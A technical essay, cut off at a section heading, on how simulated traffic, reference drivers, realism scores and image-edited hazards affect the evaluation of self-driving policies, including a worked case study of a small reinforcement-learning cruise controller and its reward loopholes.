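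The reference driver also starts with the speed and position that Waymo's software chose before the conflict. This isolates the emergency response, as the researchers intended, but hides the effect of a bad approach. Suppose a policy approaches a stalled car at 25 m/s on a road where a careful driver would do 20 m/s. With a 0.75-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², a driver needs 70.8 metres to stop from the higher speed and 48.3 metres from the lower one. If the stalled car becomes visible 60 metres ahead, a reference driver who starts at 25 m/s hits it too, so the crash looks unavoidable even though the careful driver would have stopped in time.

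Something similar happened in one of the reconstructed crashes. The original driver was driving just below the speed limit, while Waymo's software drove at the limit. The reference driver was given the software's higher speed and did not slow down before the impact, so its estimated injury risk was slightly higher than in the real crash.

Because the reference driver inherits the software's approach to the hazard, the standard it sets can also change between software versions. Kusano and colleagues describe a release that braked earlier and harder for crossing pedestrians, whereas the previous one had braked lightly and passed close by. The new release had more simulated collisions in the crossing-pedestrian group. But the way it approached pedestrians also changed when the reference driver began to act, and relative to that driver the software had only one extra collision. Waymo judged the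 new behaviour more cautious and accepted it. An evaluator can detect such a shift by reporting each driver's raw collision count for both versions, or by adding a second reference driver that chooses its own speed from the start.

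## How the simulated traffic changes the result

Every comparison between drivers takes place in simulated traffic, and the rule that moves the other vehicles can add collisions or hide them.

### The same hazard in two kinds of traffic

Suppose the ego vehicle and a car 12 metres behind it are both travelling at 15 m/s when a stalled car becomes visible 40 metres ahead. The policy starts to brake after 0.75 seconds and slows at 6 m/s², so it needs 30 metres to stop and has ten to spare. Under log playback, the run goes as follows:

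1. The follower holds 15 m/s, as it did in the recording, when the road was clear.
2. Two seconds after the ego vehicle starts to brake, it has slowed to 3 m/s and the 12-metre gap has closed.
3. The follower runs into the ego vehicle at a closing speed of 12 m/s, and the simulator records a collision.

A policy that never braked would hit the stalled car, which also counts as one collision, so the collision count does not show whether the policy stopped correctly or failed to respond.

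The crash under playback could still happen with a real driver, because one who looked away for those two seconds would cause it. A driver who braked as hard as the ego vehicle but started 0.75 seconds later would need a gap of 11.25 metres and would just avoid the crash. A driver who started a full second later would need 15 metres and would crash.

Replayed vehicles cannot avoid an added hazard. *OnCue* (Ma, Song et al., 2026) added pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles to Waymo logs so that they emerged from behind other traffic. In 124 of 644 closed-loop tests, the added road user overlapped with a replayed one. The collision trends for pedestrians and cyclists remained without those tests, but evaluators should still flag such runs, because a hazard that another car has just driven through is unrealistic.

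Suppose the policy swerves around the stalled car instead. It enters the next lane at 10 m/s, five metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s. A driver who reacts after 0.75 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs a gap of 5.8 metres to avoid a collision, so that driver would hit the ego vehicle. A car that uses the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) responds within a tenth of a second and avoids the crash, so the simulator records a pass for a dangerous swerve. Playback would have correctly recorded a collision.

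### Waymax's experiment

Fu and colleagues trained three reinforcement-learning policies in each kind of traffic and tested them in both. They used ordinary logs without added hazards.

| Traffic in training | Traffic in the test | Episodes with a collision | Episodes off the road | Distance covered, relative to the recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playback | Playback | 8.67% | 5.16% | 194% |
| Playback | IDM | 4.91% | 4.31% | 215% |
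| IDM | Playback | 25.15% | 4.91% | 163% |
| IDM | IDM | 6.50% | 3.74% | 178% |

Changing the test traffic from playback to IDM cut the collision rate by nearly half for policies trained in playback and by about three quarters for policies trained with IDM. The policies trained in playback had a lower collision rate in both tests, by a factor of almost three in playback traffic but only modestly in IDM traffic.

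Fu and colleagues believe the policies trained with IDM learned to exploit it. IDM cars stop for the ego vehicle, so a policy that trains among them has less need to learn to avoid collisions. This explanation is plausible, but others also fit the results.

One explanation is that the playback test counts collisions that the policy could not prevent. If a policy learned among IDM cars that it could slow down safely at any time, replayed cars would run into it from behind. The policies trained with IDM did cover less distance in the playback test, 163% against 194%, but this is weak evidence because the standard deviation across the three policies trained in playback was 27 percentage points. Recording which car hit the other would help to separate the two explanations, but Waymax's collision measure does not do this.

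The IDM settings may also matter. With Waymax's defaults, the target gap at 15 m/s is 32 metres. If the recorded gap is 12 metres, the formula gives a deceleration of about 12 m/s² before any hazard appears. IDM traffic therefore tends to widen its gaps early in a run, and a policy trained in it may get little practice driving close to other cars.

Policies also tend to do worse in conditions unlike their training. This may have contributed to the 25% figure, but it cannot explain the table alone, because the policies trained in playback did better in the unfamiliar IDM traffic.

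Other research suggests that playback is not always the better training traffic. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026), training in fully reactive traffic improved collision results by more than 23% over playback in the first second of a run. Training in playback gave better results between four and six seconds, and an even mix of the two was the most robust overall. Waymax's table is therefore best read as a warning about the choice of test traffic, because the same policies looked almost four times as dangerous in one kind of traffic as in the other.

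### Where the Intelligent Driver Model goes wrong

The IDM sets a car's speed based on the vehicle directly ahead of it. This works well in a queue, but hazard tests often force the ego vehicle to change lanes, which exposes several faults in the model.

Cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) ignore neighbours that are trying to merge. Suppose the ego vehicle has slowed behind a stalled car and edges towards the next lane. A human driver in that lane might slow down to make room. An IDM car holds its speed until the ego vehicle counts as the vehicle ahead, when the gap may be only two metres. Hallgarten and colleagues found this fault in nuPlan's traffic, where it made some merging collisions hard to blame on the planner. *nuPlan-R* (2025), which replaces nuPlan's IDM cars with a learned traffic model, shows a related case in which an IDM car at a junction forces its way through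 without responding to the ego vehicle.

Waymax's IDM cars change only their speed, so one whose path runs through the stalled car stops behind it for the rest of the run. The resulting queue may block an escape route that real drivers would have kept open.

Simulated drivers in IDM traffic are never distracted, because the model uses the exact gap and closing speed at every step. A stop that causes no crash in the test may therefore still cause one on a real road, where the driver behind may not be paying attention.

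A car controlled by the IDM formula can brake harder than any real car, because the formula has a setting for comfortable deceleration but no maximum. For the car five metres behind the swerving ego vehicle, Waymax's default settings give a deceleration of about 160 m/s², more than ten times what a road car can manage. Unless the simulator caps the value, the IDM car may avoid a collision that no real driver could.

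An evaluator can reduce the last two faults by delaying the IDM's response by a stated time and capping its braking at, say, 8 m/s². Some followers will then crash, and those crashes are informative because they reflect a driver with a stated reaction time and braking limit. Fixing the other two faults requires a model that can steer and respond to vehicles beside it.

### Traffic models learned from recordings

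Learned traffic models, like the one in STRIVE, can steer as well as brake. Suo, Wong and colleagues describe one in *MIXSIM* that preserves each driver's intended route. The program works out this route through the lanes from the recording. At each step, a network then chooses the vehicle's acceleration and steering based on the route and everyone else's current position. A car that took an exit in the recording still takes it, but it can slow down or move aside on the way.

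The test of how well the traffic reacts replaced the ego vehicle's recorded drive with other behaviour, including sudden braking. The figures below give the share of vehicles that collided on simulated motorways.

| Traffic model | Ego vehicle brakes | Ego vehicle drives aggressively |
|---|---|---|
| Playback | 2.92% | 2.01% |
| IDM along the recorded path | 2.14% | 2.23% |
| MixSim | 1.28% | 1.42% |

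The scenes were designed to be solvable, so a lower collision rate means better reactions. The IDM had a lower collision rate than playback when the ego vehicle braked but a slightly higher one when it drove aggressively, so reactive traffic does not always have fewer collisions. The original motorway scenes also came from a simulator, so the test did not compare the reactions with those of real drivers.

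#### How the Waymo challenge scores realism

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is the main public comparison of learned traffic models. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, a model receives one second of a recorded scene and must produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The score uses those versions to estimate how probable the recorded future is under the model.

Suppose a recorded car was travelling at 9 m/s three seconds into the scene. If 16 of the 32 simulated versions fall in the same narrow speed band, the recorded speed gets a likelihood of about 0.5. If only one does, it gets about 0.03. The scoring program repeats this for ten features:

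- speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration
- collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision
- leaving the road, distance to the road edge and running red lights

A weighted average of the ten gives a score between 0 and 1. TrajTok, which builds a vehicle's motion from a vocabulary of half-second movements, won the 2025 challenge, according to its conference paper, *TrajTok*. Its technical report, also titled *TrajTok* (2025), gives a score of 0.7852. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a nearly identical score of 0.7858 for SMART-R1, a similar model with added reinforcement learning.

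Waymo is not running formal challenges in 2026, so there are no official winners this year, but its *Challenges* page says that the leaderboards remain open. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports a realism score of 0.7145 for a new model whose behaviour a user can adjust, and still compares it with SMART-R1, which scored 0.7855. An evaluator who wants to specify how aggressive the traffic is may therefore have to accept a lower realism score.

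These scores fall in a narrow range. On the 2024 version of the measure, the rule-based simulator SUMO scored 0.653 and the learned model SMART scored 0.7511, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). A perfect score is also unattainable. *SHRED*, by Fauth, Nguyen and colleagues, estimated the highest achievable score in a related challenge, which uses nearly the same measure but also requires models to place the vehicles. Even the recorded behaviour, used as the prediction, scored only 0.692.

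They also made the traffic worse by forcing every second pedestrian in crowded scenes to collide with something, and their score rose from 0.616 to 0.624. The recordings contain apparent collisions, such as a pedestrian detected inside a car, which they think are almost certainly labelling errors. A small lead on such a measure may therefore reflect a better match to errors in the data.

A high realism score does not guarantee few collisions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a version of SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755, but collided more often than policies trained mainly by driving among copies of themselves, which scored up to 0.725.

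#### Why ordinary realism is not enough around a hazard

The realism score compares the simulation with what happened next in the recording. An edited log has no record of how traffic responded to the stalled car, because the car was added later. An evaluator can therefore score a traffic model on the original log but not on the edited one, where the other vehicles may have to do things that are rare in the training data.

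*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how far the results carry over. The researchers built 2,636 scenes from nuPlan in which the ego vehicle departs from its recording, for example by stopping, changing lanes or turning a different way. People checked that the other drivers could reasonably avoid a crash. The researchers then counted the at-fault vehicles per scene that hit the ego vehicle. For comparison, they let each learned model control the ego vehicle, as the Waymo challenge does.

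| Traffic model | Model also controls the ego vehicle | Ego vehicle departs from the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Playback | not applicable | 0.983 |
| VBD | 0.082 | 0.228 |
| SMART | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| CATK | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| TrajTok | 0.010 | 0.141 |

The three best models caused about 85% fewer collisions than playback, so they do react. But their collision counts were 11 to 15 times higher than when they controlled every vehicle. SMART and TrajTok won the Waymo challenge in 2024 and 2025, so even leading models have this weakness. CATK stayed closer to the recordings than SMART but had slightly more collisions when the ego vehicle departed from them, so a more realistic model is not necessarily more reactive.

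Part of the increase comes from the comparison itself, because a model that controls every vehicle can steer the ego vehicle away from a collision, but it loses that ability when the ego vehicle follows a separate plan. The models also updated their plans only twice a second. They may have avoided some collisions by making physically impossible movements, since about 10% of SMART's accelerations exceeded the benchmark's physical limits, compared with 0.2% in playback.

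None of these scenes contains an injected hazard. A hazard test adds an object that was not in the recording and an ego vehicle that reacts to it, so the models could do worse in such a test than they do on this benchmark. Scoring the traffic model against recordings of how drivers behaved around real breakdowns would be a useful check.

### How to read a simulated collision

The choice of traffic can change a planner's score considerably. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), the same planner scored between 21.49 and 37.65 on one set of scenes, depending on which of eight kinds of traffic surrounded it. Cautious traffic produced the lowest score, so polite drivers do not always flatter a planner. An evaluator therefore needs to examine individual collisions before attributing them to the policy:

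1. *Find the first contact.* Record which two road users touched, when, and at what speeds. Ignore later contacts, because in a real crash both vehicles would have stopped or changed course.
2. *Separate the hazard from the traffic.* Count collisions with the injected hazard apart from collisions with anyone else. Discard or flag the run if another vehicle drove through the hazard first.
3. *Record the direction.* Note whether the ego vehicle's front, side or rear made contact, and whether it was moving.
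4. *Find out what led to the contact.* Compare the run with its unedited twin to see whether the ego vehicle braked or swerved because of the hazard. Then calculate whether a driver with a stated delay and braking limit could have avoided it.
5. *Change the traffic model.* Run the same scene and policy with playback, with IDM cars that have delayed and capped braking, and with a learned model. *Driving is a Game* (2025) already tests planners on nuPlan in playback, ordinary IDM traffic and SMART traffic.

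*ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark that inserts objects into a vehicle's path, has explicit rules for the second and third steps. The ego vehicle is not at fault if it has stopped, or if another road user hits it from behind while it is moving forwards. It is at fault if its front edge makes contact, or if its side touches a pedestrian or cyclist while it is moving. A separate score counts only at-fault collisions with the inserted object.

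Rules that don't count rear-end crashes against the policy remove the false ones that playback creates, but they can also hide bad driving. If the ego vehicle swerves into the next lane five metres ahead of a faster car and is hit from behind, the crash isn't counted. The fourth step does count it, because the driver behind needed 5.8 metres to avoid the crash.

| Result across traffic models | Likely reading |
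|---|---|
| The ego vehicle drives into the hazard in all of them | The policy failed, provided that the hazard was avoidable |
| A follower hits the braking ego vehicle in playback only | Playback probably caused the crash, unless the policy braked harder than it needed to |
| A follower hits the ego vehicle even with delayed, capped braking | The policy braked too abruptly, or the recorded follower was already too close |
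| A car hits the swerving ego vehicle in playback but not in IDM traffic | The swerve relied on the other driver to brake, so check how hard |
| Nobody collides, but another car brakes at 7 m/s² | The traffic probably hid a mistake by the policy |

The last case does not show up in a collision count, but an evaluator can detect it by recording the hardest braking that the ego vehicle forced on another road user.

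Passes need a similar check, because a policy may avoid a hazard without responding to it. Ma and colleagues varied how long a hidden cyclist was visible before reaching the ego vehicle's path. In 29 scenes, the learned planner LatentDriver avoided the cyclist when it had one second of warning but hit the cyclist when it had three. The planner was driving about a second ahead of the reference vehicle that set the timing, so in the one-second version it had probably driven by before the cyclist arrived. With three seconds of warning, its median peak braking was zero.

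## A small cruise-control policy tested on five injected hazards

*Multi-Agent RL for Autonomous Driving in Waymax* (Parham Sharaf, 2025) describes a policy with seven inputs and three possible actions, the five hazards it faced, and the failed versions that came before it. The policy is small enough that a reader can trace its test results back to the formula used to train it. The source is one developer's own project page, and there is no known independent replication, so the results deserve less trust than those of a reviewed paper. It is still valuable because Sharaf explains each failure as well as the final result.

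### The policy and its training

The policy is an adaptive cruise controller. It should hold 10 m/s on an open road and slow down behind other vehicles. At each step it brakes at 4 m/s², holds its speed, or accelerates at 2 m/s². It cannot steer. Each run lasts eight seconds and starts at 20.2 m/s, the ego vehicle's speed in the recording. The surrounding cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model.

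The seven inputs are:

- the ego vehicle's speed, as a fraction of 10 m/s
- the difference between its speed and 10 m/s, as a fraction of 10 m/s
- the cosine and the sine of its heading
- the share of the run that has passed
- the gap to the nearest vehicle ahead, up to 80 metres, counting only vehicles within three metres to either side
- the closing speed to that vehicle

Only the last two describe other road users. Sharaf trained the network with proximal policy optimisation, a common form of reinforcement learning that limits how far each update can change the policy. The reward for each step is

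reward = 20 × [1 − tanh(|v_safe − v| / 4)]

v_safe = the smaller of 10 and √(2 × 3 × (gap − 7.5))

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed, and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from 0 towards 1. The safe speed v_safe is the highest speed from which the car could brake at 3 m/s² and stop 7.5 metres short of the vehicle ahead. If the gap is already smaller than 7.5 metres, v_safe is zero. With a stalled car 20 metres ahead, v_safe is 8.7 m/s. The policy receives 20 points per step at that speed and about 5 points if it drives 4 m/s faster. It loses 50 points per step for leaving the road and 200 points for a collision, which also ends the run.

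In every training run, Sharaf placed a car in the ego vehicle's path, 55 to 80 metres ahead. Half of the cars were stalled, and the others moved at up to 8 m/s. The final policy trained from scratch for 600 runs and then for another 800.

### Results on the five tests

| Test | Untrained network | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled car, 75 m ahead | Drives through it at 19.3 m/s | Stops 10.9 m behind it |
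| Car moving at 3 m/s, 55 m ahead | Drives through it at 19.3 m/s | Slows to 3.1 m/s and follows at 8.2 m |
| Lead vehicle brakes from 8 m/s to a stop | Collides, with 7 steps in contact | Stops 8.5 m behind it |
| Stopped lead vehicle drives off | Drives through it at 19.3 m/s | Slows to 3.3 m/s, then speeds up to follow |
| Car cuts in at 6 m/s | Clips it while passing | Slows from 11 to 5 m/s, then clips it |

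The distances are almost certainly measured between the centres of the vehicles. Sharaf rejected an earlier stopping distance of five metres because he thought two cars 4.7 metres long would overlap with their centres that far apart. There would actually be a gap of 0.3 metres, but his reasoning shows that he measures between centres. The cut-in result also fits this reading. The policy settled about four metres closer than its usual following distance and touched the other car. If the usual distance is the 8.2 metres in the table, the final distance was about 4.2 metres, at which the cars would touch if it was measured between centres but have ample space if it was measured between bumpers. Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019), in *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control for Adaptive Cruise Control*, instead subtract the length of the car ahead.

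Subtracting 4.7 metres leaves bumper gaps of 6.2 metres behind the stalled car, 3.5 metres behind the slow one and 3.8 metres behind the braking one. It also means that the nearest training hazards were slightly too close, because braking from 20.2 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 51.0 metres and a stalled car placed at 55 metres leaves only 50.3. This affects less than a metre of the 25-metre range, so it can't have done much harm.

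Sharaf calls the stalled car the hardest braking problem of the five because the ego vehicle approaches it at full speed. But the policy's target is 10 m/s, so it should slow from 20.2 to 10 m/s even on an empty road. At full braking this takes 2.55 seconds and 38.5 metres, which leaves almost 32 metres between the bumpers. Stopping from 10 m/s in that distance needs a deceleration of only 1.6 m/s². About half of the drop in speed is therefore not evidence that the policy responded to the hazard. Sharaf reports no run on the unedited version of the drive, so it is unclear when the policy began to respond to the stalled car.

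### Three policies that looked good in training

Sharaf lists ten failures over fourteen training runs. In three of them, the policy earned high rewards and had few or no collisions during training, but hit the stalled car when he tested it.

#### Gap inputs that never changed

At first, the surrounding cars repeated their recorded motion. Vehicles travelling at up to 24 m/s hit the slower ego vehicle from behind, and the ego vehicle was in contact with another vehicle in 15% of steps regardless of the penalty Sharaf set. When he replaced the replayed cars with reactive ones, collisions in training fell to zero.

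The new cars drove at 15 m/s and the ego vehicle at 13.5 m/s, so every car ahead pulled away. The gap input stayed at the value for "nothing ahead" throughout training, and the network never learned to use it. The policy had avoided collisions partly because there were no obstacles in its path. When Sharaf put a stalled car in the lane, the policy drove straight through it.

#### Hazards beyond the end of the run

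Sharaf then added hazards to the training runs. He first placed them 40 to 90 metres ahead, but braking was limited to 2 m/s², so stopping took 102 metres and most of the crashes were unavoidable. He doubled the braking limit and moved the hazards to between 60 and 140 metres ahead. Collisions in training fell almost to zero again, but in the stalled-car test the policy braked to about 9 m/s and hit the car.

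This had worked in training because a car that brakes from 20.2 to 9 m/s and then holds its speed covers only about 88 metres in eight seconds. It never reaches a stalled car placed more than about 92 metres ahead, measured between centres. If Sharaf spread the distances evenly, roughly 60% of the stalled cars were farther away than that. In those runs, slowing to 9 m/s avoided a collision just as well as stopping.

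*To Route or to Adapt?* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar false success in a different kind of planner. The metric was how far a planned path strayed sideways from the direction of the starting lane. Two methods scored well because their paths were almost stationary or barely depended on the scene.

Moving the hazards to between 55 and 80 metres fixed the problem for stalled cars but probably not for moving ones. An ego vehicle that slows to 10 m/s and then ignores everything covers 93 metres in a run. A car that starts 70 metres ahead and moves at 5 m/s ends the run 110 metres from the ego vehicle's starting point, so the ego vehicle never hits it. If distances and speeds are evenly spread, the ego vehicle would avoid about half of the moving hazards this way, or a quarter of the hazards in all training runs. Sharaf's statement that every run contained a guaranteed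 encounter is therefore true only in the sense that the policy had a car ahead to observe.

#### A penalty that made acceleration pay

The third policy had learned to accelerate through the obstacle. At 9 m/s and 9 metres from a stalled car, it chose to accelerate with probability 0.94. The simulator lets vehicles pass through each other, and the policy was penalised for every step in which the two cars overlapped, so driving through faster reduced the total penalty.

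An example shows the incentive, using the penalty of 50 points per step that Sharaf mentions for an earlier version. At 9 m/s and nine metres between centres, the bumpers are 4.3 metres apart and the car needs 10.1 metres to stop. With four seconds of the run left, the two choices work out as follows:

| Action | Time in contact | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at 4 m/s² | About 3.5 s, because the car stops inside the obstacle | About 1,730 points |
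| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | About 0.9 s, because the car comes out on the other side | About 440 points |

The speed reward is at most 20 points per step, too little to reverse the order. The policy had found the best solution to the problem as Sharaf had defined it, so more training would only have made it choose that solution more consistently.

Sharaf's remedy was to end the run at a collision, so that the policy loses all the reward it could still have earned. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule for much larger driving policies. However, Sharaf's 200-point collision penalty is the same at 2 m/s as at 20 m/s, so once a crash is certain, the policy gains almost nothing by reducing the impact speed.

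*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes a check that can catch such loopholes. The designer estimates the total reward for a drive that contains the bad behaviour, then for the same drive with only that behaviour changed. If the worse drive has the higher total, the reward function probably has a loophole. The table above is a check of this kind and takes a few minutes to work out with a calculator.

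Sharaf's final reward function fails another of Knox and colleagues' checks, which compares a drive that goes well until it crashes halfway with a car that never moves. Driving at 10 m/s for four seconds and then crashing earns 800 − 200 = 600 points, while standing still on an empty road for eight seconds earns about 21. The crash should not score higher. Knox and colleagues found the same fault in seven of the nine published reward functions they could check. Because of this fault, the final average of 941 points per run is poor evidence of safe driving.

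The reported collision figure doesn't help much either. Sharaf says collisions occurred in under 1% of steps over the last 200 runs. But a crash now ends the run, so each one adds only one step to the count. Two hundred full-length runs contain 16,000 steps, and 1% of those would be 160 crashes. The true number was presumably far smaller, since Sharaf also says runs ending in a collision were nearly eliminated, but only a count per run would establish it.

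### The cut-in collision

The policy failed the fifth test, and the crash was avoidable. The ego vehicle was going 11 m/s when a car moving at 6 m/s entered its lane. Sharaf gives the gap as 15 metres. Braking at 4 m/s² removes the 5 m/s of closing speed in 1.25 seconds, during which the gap shrinks by 25 / 8, or about 3.1 metres. If the 15 metres is measured between the cars' centres, the bumpers start 10.3 metres apart and are never closer than 7.2 metres, so the policy could have waited 1.4 seconds before braking and still avoided contact.

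The policy braked sooner than that. Sharaf reports that it lost 6 m/s within two seconds of the other car entering the three-metre band. Because braking was limited to 4 m/s², it must have begun early enough that the gap shrank by less than six metres. After those two seconds, the bumpers were still more than four metres apart, and the ego vehicle, at 5 m/s, was slower than the other car. So if the 15-metre figure is right, the contact came later, after the ego vehicle had sped up again or the other car had slowed down. A plot of the gap over time would show which happened.

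Late detection seems an unlikely cause, because in lanes 3.5 metres wide, a car in the next lane enters the band after moving only half a metre sideways.

#### Sharaf's explanation

Sharaf blames the training examples. The hazards in training were in the lane from the first step, so the policy was never trained on a car that appears 15 metres ahead in the middle of a run. He proposes varying when the hazard appears and letting it enter from the side.

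Lin and colleagues provide some support. They trained a cruise controller on runs that began within five metres of the desired gap, then tested it on cut-ins that left it 10 to 20 metres too close. They scored it with a penalty that combined gap error, control effort and jerkiness. The penalty was 5.8% above the optimum for starts within the training range and 17.2% above it for the cut-ins, and it rose further with shorter gaps. A controller that computed its actions from a model of the car stayed within about 0.1% of the optimum in both cases, so a good controller could handle the cut-ins. However, the experiment did not measure collisions, and each cut-in run began with the gap already too short.

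The explanation may be incomplete. Sharaf's network has no memory and receives only seven numbers, so it cannot distinguish a car that has just merged from one it has followed for some time if the numbers match. How well it responds depends on whether training covered that combination of speed, gap, closing speed and elapsed time. Early in training, before the policy had learned to brake, it probably came up behind slow cars at 11 m/s or more quite often. "Never" may therefore be too strong, although a policy that brakes well would seldom return to such a state.

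The policy also passed two tests in which the lead vehicle changed speed during the run. Sharaf describes no such changes in training, so the policy can evidently handle some events that were not in its training.

Another possibility is that the policy handles stalled cars better than moving ones. Sharaf probed the policy by giving it chosen inputs and recording the probability of each action. At 10 m/s with a gap of 30 metres, the probability of braking was 0.91. But in every probe with a car ahead, the closing speed equalled the ego vehicle's own speed, so the car ahead was stationary. No probe tested the state that seems to matter here, a short gap behind a slightly faster car.

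#### An experiment that would test it

A first test, which needs no training, would start the ego vehicle at 11 m/s, 15 metres behind a car already in its lane and moving at 6 m/s. It would also set the elapsed time to match the cut-in. If the policy still hits the car, the sideways entry is not the cause.

The second test retrains the policy in four versions: with the original hazards, with hazards that appear at random times, with hazards that enter from the side, and with both changes. All four should train for the same number of runs, because otherwise an improvement could come from more practice. Training each version five times, from different random starting weights, takes 20 sessions. Sharaf reports 20 to 50 minutes per session on a laptop, so the experiment would take about 7 to 17 hours.

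The developer would then run every version on cut-ins with gaps and speeds he had not used before. If Sharaf is right, the new versions should avoid crashes that the original still has, and the two single changes would show whether the timing or the sideways movement matters more. The developer should also repeat the other four tests, in case the new training makes the policy worse at stopping for a stalled car.

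### What the four passes leave open

The stalled-car and slow-car tests lie within the training range. Half the training runs had a stalled car 55 to 80 metres ahead, so the test with a stalled car at 75 metres nearly repeats the training task. Passing it shows the policy learned this task, which the three earlier versions had not. The braking and stop-and-go tests are better evidence that the policy can handle new situations.

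Sharaf also used the five tests as the acceptance criteria during development, and he changed the reward, the braking limit and the hazards after earlier versions failed the stalled-car test. Knox and colleagues warn that a reward function tuned by trial and error may suit only the conditions in which the designer tested it. New hazards chosen after the policy was final would be a fairer test, but five would still be too few to estimate a failure rate.

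Training and testing appear to use a single recorded scene. Sharaf refers to edits of "the real WOD scenario", gives one starting speed and names map diversity as a remaining limitation. Using one scene restricts what the tests can show about how the policy finds the car ahead. The policy looks for vehicles in a band extending three metres to either side of the ego vehicle's heading, so the band appears to run straight ahead even where the road bends. On a curve with a radius of 300 metres, a stalled car would enter the band only when it was about 42 metres away, too late to stop from 20 m/s. On a straight road, a car parked 2.5 metres to the side would count as a lead vehicle, and the policy might brake for it. None of the five tests would reveal either fault.

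Within the band, the policy receives the exact gap and closing speed from the simulator, so the results concern braking decisions only.

Sharaf reports only one final policy, so the effect of chance in training is also unknown. Scores can vary widely between training runs, and Jaeger and colleagues averaged most of their experiments over five. One older design they retrained scored 22 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 14 between runs.

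The untrained network is a very weak baseline. It hit the obstacle at the same 19.3 m/s in three tests, as a car with no control input might. The reward that Sharaf used to train the network contains a better baseline, a complete driving rule that brakes when the speed is above v_safe and accelerates when it is below. On paper, this rule passes the cut-in test, which the trained network failed. At a gap of 15 metres, v_safe is 6.7 m/s, so a car following the rule at 11 m/s would brake at once. It would match the other car's speed with about seven metres between the bumpers, then keep slowing and let the gap grow.

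## Hazards inserted into camera images

Sharaf's cruise controller received the exact gap to the stalled car at every step. A policy that drives from camera images has to recognise the car, estimate its distance and detect that it is not moving. A test that supplies boxes and a map cannot reveal errors in any of these tasks.

Late detection alone can cause a collision. A policy that reacts and brakes like the driver in the earlier example needs 48.3 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so it might pass an object-level test at that speed with the stalled car 50 metres ahead. But if it first detects the car in the camera images at 30 metres, it can stop in time only from 15 m/s or less.

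Evaluators add the hazard to the recorded images so that the test includes detecting it. They can repaint part of an image, build a 3D model of the street and place a vehicle in it, or generate new video of the whole scene.

### Repainted, reconstructed and generated scenes

In local editing, an image-editing model receives a camera frame and a written instruction, such as to add a pedestrian on the road ahead, and repaints part of the frame. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) replaces one front-camera frame with its edited version and runs the planner again. The planner's other inputs stay fixed, so any change in the output comes from the edited image.

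Placing a hazard at an exact distance in a camera image is hard because its apparent distance depends on where it touches the road in the picture. For a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, with a focal length of 1,250 pixels, a car 40 metres away touches the road 47 pixels below the horizon, and a car 30 metres away touches it 63 pixels below. A vertical error of 16 pixels therefore moves the hazard by ten metres. If the editor draws a 1.8-metre-wide car at the correct size for 40 metres but 16 pixels too low, the picture shows a car only 1.35 metres wide at 30 metres, and the planner receives contradictory evidence about distance.

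In *TrafficImag* (2026), a benchmark of edited views from roadside cameras, the editor GPT Image 2 succeeded in 90.0% of vehicle removals but only 76.7% of insertions. An inserted vehicle needs the right lane, heading, size, lighting and contact with the ground. Edits can also alter other vehicles or the road layout without an error message. For *SparseWAM* (2026), two annotators therefore inspected every edited image.

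Reconstruction uses all the images in a recording to build a model of the scene. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that learns the colour and density at each point, while Gaussian splatting represents the scene as many soft-edged coloured blobs. Driving simulators built on either method can store vehicles as separate objects, so an evaluator can move a recorded car into the ego vehicle's lane. The software then renders the view from wherever the ego vehicle has gone, which makes closed-loop tests possible.

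Both *RAP* (2025) and *SimVTA* (2026) warn of visual errors when the view moves away from the recorded path. While a policy that brakes for a stalled car stays close to that path, one that swerves leaves it, and its images may deteriorate just as it avoids the crash.

Video generators can produce all the camera views from a map and a list of boxes, so they do not need good recorded views of each object. However, they may not make the requested change. In an example from *LangDriveCTRL* (2025), the general video model Cosmos failed to insert a black sedan and added unrequested pedestrians. On 20 scenarios in *TrafficImag*, three video generators made the requested change in 35% to 55% of cases.

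| Method | Consistency across cameras | Consistency over time | View after the policy acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local editing | The editor has to make matching changes in each view | Each further frame needs its own matching edit | Stays at the recorded viewpoint |
| Reconstruction | All views come from one three-dimensional model | The object keeps its shape and follows a set path | Changes with the ego vehicle, with more errors away from the recorded path |
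| Generated video | The model learns to match the views, without a guarantee | An object's appearance can drift | Fixed in advance in the open-loop tests described below |

### ExceptionDrive

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ExceptionDrive*, used local editing to add hazards to nuScenes recordings. They defined 21 tasks in six families: sudden emergence, lane blockage, conflicts while passing through a gap, signals and rules, intersections, and damaged road surfaces. They built the benchmark in five steps:

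1. They combined 850 scenes with the 21 tasks, which gave 17,850 combinations.
2. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, judged whether each scene suited the task. It accepted 3,446 combinations, or 19.31%.
3. The model wrote an instruction for each affected camera view, and an image editor added the hazard.
4. A model reviewed the edits for realism, correctness and agreement between cameras. This left 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes.
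5. A detector located each hazard on the ground as a four-cornered region, which the researchers checked against the intended position.

The process has no separate geometric check, so agreement between cameras depends on the matching instructions and the review. The researchers kept the planner's historical information as recorded. If that information includes earlier camera frames, the hazard is missing from them and appears suddenly in the edited frame.

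In a human audit of 168 randomly chosen pairs that the model had approved, 163 passed. If the same failure rate holds for all 3,181 pairs, about 95 are faulty. Allowing for sampling error, the faulty share is plausibly between roughly 1% and 7%, which is too small to explain the planners' results. However, an image that convinces a person may still be unusual input for a planner.

#### Four metrics

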